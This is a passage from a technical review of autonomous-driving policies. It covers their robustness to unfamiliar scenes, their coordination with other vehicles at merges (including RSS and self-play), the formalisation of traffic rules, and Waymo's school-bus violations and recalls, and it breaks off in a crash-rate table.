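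Construction sites gave similar results. When the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++ depended on the main warning sign. Without it, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to 0, while SimLingo's fell only from 76 to 56. In every case, the construction site still blocked the lane. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the policies respond to familiar objects instead of reasoning about free space. They also suggest that TransFuser++ had learned the particular lidar pattern of CARLA's construction site, but their evidence is a comparison with SimLingo, which differs in many ways besides having no lidar. Testing TransFuser++ with altered lidar data and unchanged images would be more convincing.

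A detection error can also be harmless. When the researchers parked familiar cars at unusual angles, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often reported the angle at which CARLA normally parks them. In some of these cases, the self-driving car still steered past safely. An accuracy test would mark the detection as wrong anyway, and the same error could matter in a narrower gap.

The most extreme obstacles were five walls across the road, four printed with a full-size photograph of a road and one of plain brick. All four systems' combined scores fell from around 100 to zero, so they failed at the brick wall too. At one of the printed walls, SimLingo adjusted its planned path to the road in the photograph and identified a vehicle in it. Such a picture might briefly fool a human driver, but TransFuser++ had lidar, which measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it.

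Groups of pedestrians walking along the lane also caused problems. The car should stay behind them or overtake safely, but SimLingo hit someone in 87 percent of the runs, and its combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7. In one example it planned to slow down but didn't identify the pedestrians. Its text often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there, presumably because those are what a car follows in its training data.

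### Responses that carried over

The policies did much better when the right response was to slow down. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often classified deer and zebras as pedestrians, which is incorrect but leads to the right action. HiP-AD placed its boxes around the animals' legs. The networks had more trouble with pigs and crocodiles, which they often missed or misclassified. So the policies had learned something more general than stopping for CARLA's pedestrians, but their response still depended on the animal's shape.

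CARLA's standard scenarios include emergency vehicles that enter a junction when the self-driving car has right of way. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often when an ordinary car did the same. Both seem to have learned that only emergency vehicles fail to give way, even though the other car's position and speed were enough to predict the conflict. PlanT 2.0 received those positions directly, so better detection wouldn't fix this failure either.

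Partly covering stop signs with snow or stickers made no difference to three of the four systems. The fourth, SimLingo, still recognised the signs, but its rate of stop-sign violations rose from 6 to 33 percent because it stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as a violation. A tester who looked only at the score would probably conclude that SimLingo had failed to detect the signs.

The policies also mostly ignored things that didn't matter, such as a construction site on the other side of the road, a crowd on the pavement or a picture of a child on a bus stop. In one exception, PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that it could have driven past, apparently because the mailbox stood where a construction cone often stands. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo also drove about 10 percent more slowly on these routes than on the ordinary ones.

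This last category is the weakest evidence of understanding, because a policy that ignored everything unfamiliar would pass all of it. Such a policy would also hit hay bales and walls, as these systems did. Ignoring a harmless object is good evidence of understanding only if the same policy responds when the object is in the way. *Fail2Drive* has both kinds of route, but its pairs don't move the same object from a harmless place to a dangerous one, which would be a useful addition.

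### From CARLA to real images

CARLA has a small stock of vehicles, obstacles and scripted events, and its images are only roughly realistic. In its standard scenarios, pedestrians appear only when they are about to affect how the car should drive, so a network can learn to react to every pedestrian. On real streets, it would have to learn which pedestrians to react to. Training in CARLA may therefore produce shortcuts that training on real streets would remove, so the 22.8 percent drop is not an estimate for cars on the road.

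Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that robustness in CARLA is a necessary condition for robustness in the real world. That claim is too strong for a network trained on real images, which might fail in CARLA because the simulator's graphics look different. The argument is more persuasive for networks trained in CARLA, since they fail even with the graphics they were trained on.

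Similar failures appear in more realistic tests. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) placed a stationary vehicle in front of a VLA in 24 reconstructed scenes and let the model keep replanning as the car approached. Frontal collisions rose from about one in four runs to about four in five. The car had driven 18 of the scenes without a collision before the vehicle was added, and it collided in 13 of those afterward. Rerunning the unedited scenes produced no comparable increase, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the result.

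*ReactBench-AD* (2026) tested four VLAs and two world-action models, which also predict how the scene will develop. The models reacted weakly, and often barely at all, to objects that appeared in the car's path. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compared six policies with human drivers on a measure of sensitivity to hazards that runs from −1 to 1. Humans scored 0.57, and the policies scored between 0.00 and 0.10. Some of these policies score well on standard tests, which fits the results from driving with old images.

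### Later systems on the same routes

Researchers have since run newer systems on *Fail2Drive*. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several, including its own system, which decides at each moment whether SimLingo should write text before acting. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) gave SimLingo further training on its own mistakes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) added a layer of checks and recovery manoeuvres around existing planners. *LEAD* (Nguyen, 2026) introduced TFv6, a successor to TransFuser++. According to *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), TFv6 uses one wide camera, lidar and radar.

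| System | Ordinary routes (%) | Changed routes (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0 | 52.7 | 28.8 |
| AlignDrive | 75.7 | 62.7 | 17.2 |
| SimLingo with RoG-DAgger | 80.3 | 63.0 | 21.5 |
| BevAD | 83.3 | 68.7 | 17.6 |
| SimLingo with BLUE | 84.0 | 59.0 | 29.8 |
| TFv6 | 93.3 | 70.7 | 24.3 |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0 | 75.0 | 21.1 |
| SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0 | 85.7 | 81.0 | 5.5 |
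| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95.3 | 85.3 | 10.5 |

Excluding AutoAgent0, the other seven systems succeed on an average of 65 percent of the changed routes, compared with 48 percent for the original seven. But their average relative drop from ordinary to changed routes is 22.9 percent, almost the same as for the original seven. They drive better overall but are not much less dependent on familiar scenes. BridgeDrive, the best of them, fails on 5 percent of the ordinary routes and 25 percent of the changed ones.

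AutoAgent0 reduced the drop much more. It detects objects separately, rejects paths that break fixed rules about collisions and free space, and looks for another manoeuvre when no path passes. Some of the routes were used for calibration, but the gain was just as large on the remaining 160, where SparseDriveV2's success on changed routes rose from 52.5 to 85.0 percent.

One experiment with AutoAgent0 is compatible with the lesson from PlanT 2.0, though it seems to contradict it. When the researchers replaced AutoAgent0's description of the scene with the true one from the simulator, SparseDriveV2's success over all the routes rose from 83.4 to 90.3 percent, and they concluded that perception was the main remaining bottleneck. AutoAgent0's rules reject any path that runs into an object in the description, so its remaining errors come more often from objects missing from the description. PlanT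 2.0 has no such rules, and a true description doesn't help if the planner hasn't learned what to do with it.

Training can also teach the missing responses. Zhong and colleagues trained SimLingo with a form of DAgger, the method described earlier in which an expert corrects the policy in situations it gets itself into. Before this training, SimLingo often kept its speed and crashed at fully blocked roads. Afterward it slowed down and stopped at them, although none of the training routes contained a fully blocked road.

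Zhong and colleagues also removed one cause of causal confusion. An expert with access to the simulator's data may brake for a vehicle that the policy's camera can't see. The policy then has to connect the braking with something else in the image. They therefore restricted the expert to planning with only the road users in the policy's field of view. Without this restriction, the success rate on Bench2Drive was 2.9 percentage points lower. Nguyen narrowed similar gaps between expert and policy when developing TFv6.

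*ReactBench-AD* briefly fine-tuned ReCogDrive on scenes edited to contain imminent hazards. The model then braked much harder for such hazards, including in completely real scenes and for objects that were not in the fine-tuning data. Its ordinary driving was only slightly worse. This suggests that at least some of these failures arise because the training data has too few examples where the correct action is to stop, and that the networks can learn from such examples without being redesigned.

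## Coordinating with other vehicles

Coordinating with other drivers means settling who goes first. A car can detect everything on the road and still misjudge this, as two policies did in *Fail2Drive* when ordinary cars failed to give way to them. Coordination is harder to specify than lane keeping because the right action depends on what another driver decides, and that decision depends on what the car does.

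### Two drivers and one gap

Suppose a self-driving car on a slip road and a human-driven car in the main lane are each 80 metres from the point where the lanes join, travelling at 20 metres per second. If neither changes speed, they arrive side by side after four seconds. They also arrive side by side if both brake gently or both speed up equally. But if one speeds up by 1 metre per second each second and the other slows at the same rate, they will be 16 metres apart after four seconds, and the faster one can go first.

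The table gives each outcome two made-up penalties, the first for the self-driving car and the second for the human driver. A penalty of 20 stands for emergency braking, and the small numbers stand for short delays.

| | Human goes first | Human holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes first** | 20, 20 | 0, 1 |
| **Car holds back** | 1, 0 | 3, 3 |

If one driver goes first and the other holds back, the outcome is stable, because neither could do better by changing only their own choice. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. There are two such outcomes, one with the car going first and one with the human going first, and the costs alone don't determine which will happen. If p is the probability that the human goes first, the car's average cost is 20p for going first and p + 3(1 − p) for holding back. Holding back is better whenever p is above 3/22, or about 14 percent. If each driver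 thinks the other is more likely than that to go first, both hold back, and they can keep waiting for each other.

Traffic law usually determines which vehicle goes first. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, treat a merge as a case where the joining vehicle must give way to traffic with higher priority. Each vehicle is responsible only for the stretch of road the rules assign to it. This works well in light traffic, but in dense traffic the joining vehicle may never be able to merge unless another vehicle makes room.

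Drivers coordinate mostly by watching how other vehicles move. One eases off, and the other notices and moves over. Cars could also use radio messages to share their planned speeds or agree on an order. They would then not have to guess what a driver intends, but only if both vehicles have compatible equipment and do what they announced. An earlier design by Bozga and Sifakis went further and had a central program allocate free space to every vehicle. Their 2024 design drops the central program, and each car acts on what it can detect nearby. The networks described so far also rely on observed motion, since none of them receives messages from other cars.

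### Predicting first and planning second

A conventional pipeline forecasts the other driver's path and then plans around it. Let C(a, b) be the cost to the car if it takes action a and the other driver takes action b. The planner picks the action with the lowest value of

Σ_b P(b) × C(a, b)

where P(b) is the forecast probability of b. The forecast is the same whatever the car does.

Suppose that drivers in dense traffic make room for a merging car 10 percent of the time, but 90 percent of the time once it has begun to move over. Going carries a penalty of 20 if the other driver doesn't make room and none otherwise. Waiting carries a penalty of 10, because there is always another car behind. A fixed forecast uses the 10 percent figure even though moving over would change it, so going has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 20 = 18 and the car waits. It repeats the calculation for each car that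 follows and keeps waiting. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

One remedy is to replace P(b) with P(b | a), the probability of each response given the car's own action. The expected cost of going then falls to 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the car merges. Joint prediction similarly assigns probabilities to combinations of paths, such as "the car goes first and the human eases off", instead of forecasting each vehicle separately.

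Probabilities estimated from recordings can be misleading. Human drivers often start to move over because somebody has already made room. The 90 percent would then partly describe when people choose to merge, not how others respond to a car that pushes in. A planner that treats it as a response rate will push in too readily. This may be one reason for the aggressive behaviour that Ullrich and colleagues reported in planners whose forecasts assume that others will respond.

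Game-theoretic planning assigns the other driver a set of costs, as in the table, rather than relying on recorded frequencies. The planner then searches for a pair of actions where neither driver would do better by changing only their own. This gives the other driver a reason to respond, but the planner has to guess their costs and choose an equilibrium when there are several. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of vehicles. Six vehicles with four options each have 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations of actions.

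Many planners still treat other road users' futures as fixed, and this can work well. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) train a planner called CLAP-AD to choose a path and then score several speeds along it. One score reflects how close each speed would bring the car to other road users. For training, they compute this score from the road users' recorded positions, so those road users never brake or make room in response to a different speed. Even so, replacing UniAD's planner with CLAP-AD raised UniAD's driving score on Bench2Drive from 45.81 to 74.29.

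On the second version of NAVSIM, the same method made another network safer but slower. In the harder stage, the network's score for avoiding collisions rose from 79.9 to 90.3, while its score for progress fell from 89.6 to 78.8. One would expect this from a planner that assumes nobody will make room, but a more cautious choice among the speeds could have the same effect.

There is little controlled evidence on whether connecting prediction more closely to planning helps. *Bench2Drive-Plan* compared a planner that forecast other vehicles' movements in parallel with its own path to a version that fed features from those forecasts into the planner. The first had a driving score of 60.01 and the second 58.39, so the connection didn't help in this case. But the simulator's traffic follows fairly simple rules, so the planner had less to learn about how other vehicles respond than it would on a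 real road.

*DriveMind* (2026) added a running estimate of other road users' intentions to a driving model, and the model's driving score rose from 68.50 to 81.37. Two of the largest improvements were with oncoming vehicles and at junctions without signals, where the car most needs to know what others intend.

### A following distance that can be proved safe

Instead of forecasting what another driver will do, a car can prepare for the worst that the driver could reasonably do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned this idea into a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It covers cutting in, right of way and places with poor visibility, but its best-known rule is about following another car. The minimum safe gap is

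d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if this is negative. The symbols are:

- d_min, the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car
- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the rear car's response time
- a_accel, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b_min, the least braking the rear car will apply afterwards
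- b_max, the hardest braking expected from the front car

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

Take two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared. The rear car brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the front car at up to 8. Then

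d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375

or about 40.4 metres. Most of this is due to the assumption that the rear car brakes only half as hard as the front one. If it could be relied on to brake at 6 metres per second squared, 22 metres would be enough.

The proof that this distance prevents rear-end collisions works by induction:

1. The rear car starts to drive only when the gap is safe.
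2. While the gap stays safe, there can be no collision, because the gap would have to become unsafe first.
3. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate by at most a_accel for ρ seconds. It must then brake by at least b_min. The formula covers exactly this worst case, so the car doesn't reach the one in front.
4. Either the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops and waits until it is. In both cases the argument returns to an earlier step.

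The rear car therefore never hits the front one, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. If every driver kept to all the rules and assumptions, there would be no collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for movement along the road using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The RSS rules are meant only to ensure that a car never causes a collision, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't prevent others from driving into it.

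Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car can't know the true value of b_max, the front car's maximum braking. If it is 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe gap is 45.4 metres, and a car following at 40.4 metres may hit the one in front. Setting b_max extremely high would mean treating every car ahead as if it were already standing still. That would raise the gap to 65.4 metres in this example and, they argue, prevent a normal flow of traffic. They propose that regulators choose reasonable values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. The proof therefore depends on a public decision about how much risk to accept.

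Perception errors have a similar effect. Overestimating the gap by 5 metres uses up the same margin, and a vehicle that the car hasn't detected doesn't enter the formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that at least two independent sensing systems should detect every object. They aim for one fatality per billion hours of driving and estimate that, with this redundancy, on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to validate the sensing. If each of two systems failed once in about 30,000 hours, independent failures would coincide about once in a billion hours. This argument from independence has the weakness discussed earlier. Later researchers have worked on building uncertainty about perception into the rule itself. One such proposal is PURSS, cited in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022).

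RSS limits what a car may do at a merge, but it doesn't determine who goes first. With the numbers above, a 5-metre car joining between two others needs 40.4 metres both in front and behind, so the gap must be about 86 metres long. Drivers who keep two seconds apart at this speed leave only 40 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that a careful driver must never affect anyone else, because a car that waited for such a gap would block traffic. Assuming harder braking shortens the required gap, but even at 6 metres per second squared it is 49 metres, so someone still has to make room.

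### Learning from copies of itself

Reinforcement learning can teach a car to make room for others, or prompt them to make room for it, if the other cars in the simulator are learning too. In self-play, copies of the same policy control all the cars. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained this way in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any recordings of human driving. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

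Each simulated world contained up to 150 road users. The policy received positions and speeds, not camera images. The reward favoured reaching a destination and staying in lane, and it penalised collisions, harsh movements, and running red lights and stop signs. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues varied the weight of each part of the reward from one road user to another, so a driver with a low penalty for running red lights might run them. Each copy of the policy received its own weights but not those of other road users, so it had to infer from their movements whether they were likely to give way.

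The cars learned to merge late in training. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one. After 100 million training steps, counted over all vehicles, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they mostly avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. At 5 billion, some cars merged, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed. By 100 billion steps, or about 90 million kilometres, every car got through reliably, even though nobody had programmed an order for them to go in.

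The policy then outscored planners built specifically for three benchmarks. On Waymax, one of the three, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that five of these were avoidable and the policy's fault. *TerraZero* (2026), a newer self-play policy, scores higher still on nuPlan, another of the three benchmarks. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extended the approach to camera images by using a self-play policy with exact information to teach DrivoR, the planner from the experiments with old images.

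These tests don't show how well such a policy coordinates with people. nuPlan and Waymax use scenes recorded from human traffic, but in these tests a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controls how the other cars react. CARLA's vehicles follow programmed rules. In another test, the policy averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for US drivers, but every other road user was a copy of the policy, with settings that made all of them put safety first. The copies had learned the same habits together, which a human driver would not share.

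*DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car among recorded and formula-driven traffic, and found no consistent advantage for self-play in six closed-loop evaluations. Either self-play adds less than Gigaflow's results suggest, or these tests don't require much negotiation.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used a map of Tartu, Estonia, to set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line. Copies of a self-play policy drove both cars. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of the encounters. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, which car went first changed in only one encounter. The copies coordinated through shared habits that had almost nothing to do with the markings, and these would have confused a human on the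 side road who expected to wait.

The reward in this experiment had no term for stop lines, and the network was about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had far less training, so the result doesn't show that Gigaflow's policy has the same fault. But it suggests that even if copies of a policy never collide with each other, this is poor evidence that they follow the conventions people use. This experiment's policy also got stuck in CARLA when it tried to pass a vehicle while another approached. Both cars braked, and neither then moved out of the way. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policy relied too heavily on others to cooperate.

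Some researchers have tried adding a little human driving data to training. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that, with 100 training maps, 30 minutes of human demonstrations reduced at-fault collisions among formula-driven cars from 28.9 to 16.8 percent of runs. Three hours of demonstrations reduced them only to 21.8 percent, while training on 10,000 maps with no human data reduced them to 3.2 percent. For avoiding collisions, variety in the training maps seems to matter more than human examples. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses the separate problem of learning who normally goes first by rewarding the policy for behaving as a model of human drivers would.

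### Scores for merging, overtaking and giving way

Bench2Drive reports a separate success rate for each of its five skills, three of which mainly concern coordination. The table shows recent figures, in percent. PLUTO receives the exact scene from the simulator, while the other systems use sensors. The last three rows come from *Scene-Adaptive VLA* (2026), whose method, marked SA, changes which layers of SimLingo run in each scene. The MindDrive figures come from the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

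| System | Merging | Overtaking | Giving way | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | 33.75 | 44.44 | 40.00 | *Bench2Drive-Plan* |
| DriveTransformer | 39.06 | 30.43 | 0.00 | *Bench2Drive-Plan* |
| MindDrive | 32.89 | 75.56 | 50.00 | *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* |
| Orion | 25.00 | 71.11 | 30.00 | *Scene-Adaptive VLA* |
| SimLingo | 54.01 | 57.04 | 53.33 | *Scene-Adaptive VLA* |
| SimLingo with SA | 47.50 | 68.88 | 50.00 | *Scene-Adaptive VLA* |

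*DriveMind*'s estimates of intention raised the success rate from 57.78 to 91.11 percent for overtaking and from 30 to 70 percent for giving way. The gain for giving way is less reliable because it comes from fewer routes. Bench2Drive has five routes for each type of scenario, with nine types for overtaking and two for giving way, so the gains are 15 more successes on 45 routes and four more on ten. Scores can also differ almost as much between evaluations. UniAD's score for giving way is 33.33 percent in *Bench2Drive-Plan* and 10 percent in *Scene-Adaptive VLA*.

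The labels can also mislead. In the two scenarios for giving way, the car makes room for an emergency vehicle or for an oncoming vehicle that cuts into its lane on a bend. Yielding to cross traffic at a junction without signals counts as merging, as do leaving a highway and pulling out of a parking space. A merging score therefore averages very different tasks. The five planners in *Bench2Drive-Plan* had average driving scores ranging from 70 to 100 in one scenario with slow traffic, but from 13 to 40 for left turns at junctions without signals.

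All five planners receive the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles, so failing to detect a car can't explain their poor results at these junctions. Camera-based systems can also miss cars, and a later section covers networks that recognise a colliding vehicle too late. A good merging score doesn't prove that a system can negotiate, because the planner with old images passed every route with a merge from a slip road just by slowing down.

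### When robotaxis blocked San Francisco's streets

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dark signals with their hazard lights flashing. Others stopped in the middle of junctions, and drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the following afternoon, according to Mission Local (2025).

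Waymo said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but that the scale of the outage had created unusual conditions (Friedman, 2025, *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage*). At a four-way stop, drivers take turns in order of arrival, and when the order is unclear, one of them has to edge forward. With long queues on every side, the order is often unclear, and a car that does not move until the order is clear may wait a long time.

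But difficulty in negotiating may not have been the main cause. The outage also knocked out mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that robotaxis could lose contact with the remote staff who assist them. The two problems can make each other worse, because a car that can't get through a junction alone needs help most when many others need it too. Cars running the same software are also likely to hesitate in the same circumstances, so a weakness that would delay one human driver can stop much of a fleet at once.

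## Traffic rules, and the evidence from public roads

Waymo's cars follow a traffic rule when they treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. Rule following ought to be easier to check than coordination, because legislators have already written the requirements. But they wrote them for people, and a computer needs every condition spelled out.

### The school-bus rule as a formula

US drivers have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In Texas, Section 545.066 of the Transportation Code requires drivers approaching from either direction to stop before reaching a bus that has stopped with its signals on. They may not go again until the bus moves off, the bus driver waves them on or the signals go off. A driver on a separate roadway doesn't have to stop.

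The table breaks this into conditions that are true or false at each moment.

| Symbol | Condition | What perception supplies | What legal or local knowledge supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | A school bus has stopped for students | The vehicle, its type and its speed | What counts as a school bus |
| s | Its stop signals are on | Flashing red lights, extended stop arm | Which signals create the duty to stop |
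| r | The car and the bus are on the same roadway | Lanes, barriers, medians | What separates two roadways |
| a | The car has not yet reached the bus | Both positions | Nothing more |
| h | The car is standing still | The car's own speed | Nothing more |
| e | The driver may go again | Bus moving, driver waving or signals off | Which of these events count |

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment", and p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true, which must happen eventually. p W q is the same except that q may never happen, in which case p stays true for good. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then", the rule becomes two formulas:

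G( (b ∧ s ∧ r ∧ a) → (a U (h ∨ e)) )

G( (b ∧ s ∧ r ∧ a ∧ h) → (h W e) )

The first requires the car to stay short of the bus until the car has stopped or is allowed to continue. The second requires a stopped car to stay stopped until it is allowed to go. A program can check both against a log of the drive, whatever kind of network drove the car.

The condition r shows why perception isn't enough, because the same camera images can call for different actions in different states. Suppose a bus stops on a road with two lanes each way and a left-turn lane between them, and a car approaches from the opposite direction. In Texas, the car must stop, because state law doesn't count a turn lane as a separation. In California, the car may continue, because the road has at least two lanes in each direction.

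A working version also needs numbers that the statute doesn't contain. At 35 miles an hour, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 38 metres to stop. If the signals come on when the car is 20 metres away, it can't comply at that rate of braking, so the engineer has to add an exception or make the car slow down earlier. The second formula forbids a car that stopped 200 metres back in a queue from moving up, unless the engineer limits the distance at which the formula applies.

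Such choices affect how many violations a tester counts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, used a broad definition in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to Waymo. The definition included passing a bus that was only preparing to load, such as one whose stop arm had just begun to extend.

### When rules conflict

Planners that rank rules, as described earlier, break the least important ones first. One way to do this is to list each plan's violations in order of importance and compare the lists from the left. A lower-ranked rule matters only if the plans are equal on everything above it. Suppose a car has stopped for a school bus and its software concludes that it is blocking a vehicle with priority, such as a public bus:

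| Plan | Collision | Passes a stopped school bus | Blocks a priority vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drive on | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the columns in this order, the car waits. If the last two rules change places, it drives on. But the wrong order has no effect unless the software classifies the car as blocking someone, because otherwise waiting breaks no rule. An engineer could test the car for months without finding the mistake, until a change elsewhere in the software makes the conflict appear.

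Some planners add up weighted penalties instead. If the penalty for passing a stopped school bus is 10 points and blocking traffic adds half a point per second, the car waits 20 seconds and then passes the bus. A strict ranking avoids this, but it would keep a car waiting indefinitely behind a bus with a jammed stop arm. Somebody has to decide when the normal rule no longer makes sense, and robotaxi companies rely partly on remote staff for that.

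### Waymo's cars and school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta next to a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off, and passed the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week and said there had very likely been other such incidents.

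The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles between 19 August and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one of them, the district wrote, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

Waymo installed new software in stages from 5 to 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, formally reporting a defect it believed it had already fixed. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations.

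The district complained that five of the 19 violations came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo described its software updates. Those five are weak evidence that the updates failed, because they all happened before Waymo had finished installing them, and the cars involved may still have had the old version. The later incidents are stronger evidence. By mid-January the district's count was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported another incident on 25 March 2026.

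On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and find out why incidents continued. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the remedy was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

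St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo replied it had received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer records the violation.

### What is known about the causes

Waymo explained the original defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. The remedy stopped the software from prioritizing getting out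 of the way over staying stopped.

So the wrong ranking began to matter only when the prediction method changed. Tests of prediction alone might not have revealed the problem, since the new method may have been more accurate on average.

The incident of 12 January 2026 had another cause. The NTSB gives preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car with nobody inside was approaching an Austin school bus from the opposite direction, on an undivided road with two lanes each way and a left-turn lane. It was the first vehicle to stop, which satisfied the first formula. It then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No". The car broke the second formula by driving past while the stop arms were still out.

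The remedy described in the recall could not have prevented this, because the car wasn't trying to get out of anyone's way. A better way of combining the agent's answer with the car's own evidence might have. Suppose the sensors indicate a 95 percent chance that the signals are on, and agents answer correctly 99 percent of the time, with errors independent of the car's. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is still

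(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.16

or about one in six. These figures are invented, but they show that even a very reliable agent's answer may not justify passing the bus. The car could ask a second person, or wait until its own cameras no longer detected a stop arm.

The Atlanta case may have a third cause. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. If so, s was true but the car could not observe it directly. The students getting off and the crossing arm at the front of the bus would still have been strong clues.

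This evidence doesn't show that end-to-end learning caused the violations. Waymo trains its main model end to end but checks paths in a separate layer, and it hasn't disclosed which part contained the faulty priority. A pipeline of hand-written modules could fail in much the same way, as Uber's did in Tempe. The evidence doesn't rule out learning as the cause either, because the changed prediction method may have been learned. The NTSB is still investigating the Austin incidents. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

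Wrong priorities may also have played a part in a June 2026 recall, issued after Waymo cars drove into construction zones on freeways. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zones, or both. It began installing an update on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June. But Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that its cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. Waymo has since taken its cars off freeways again.

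Rivers describes a second recall, of cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled them to. The requirement has the same form as the second school-bus formula, except that the officer decides when the car may go. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

### Crash rates for the whole fleet

The same fleet has far fewer crashes than human drivers. Waymo's latest figures cover 271 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The comparison is with an average human driver covering the same distance in the same areas, and it includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

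Waymo gives each result as a percentage and as a number of crashes avoided, so readers can estimate how many crashes there were. The injury figure comes from Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), which quotes Waymo.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
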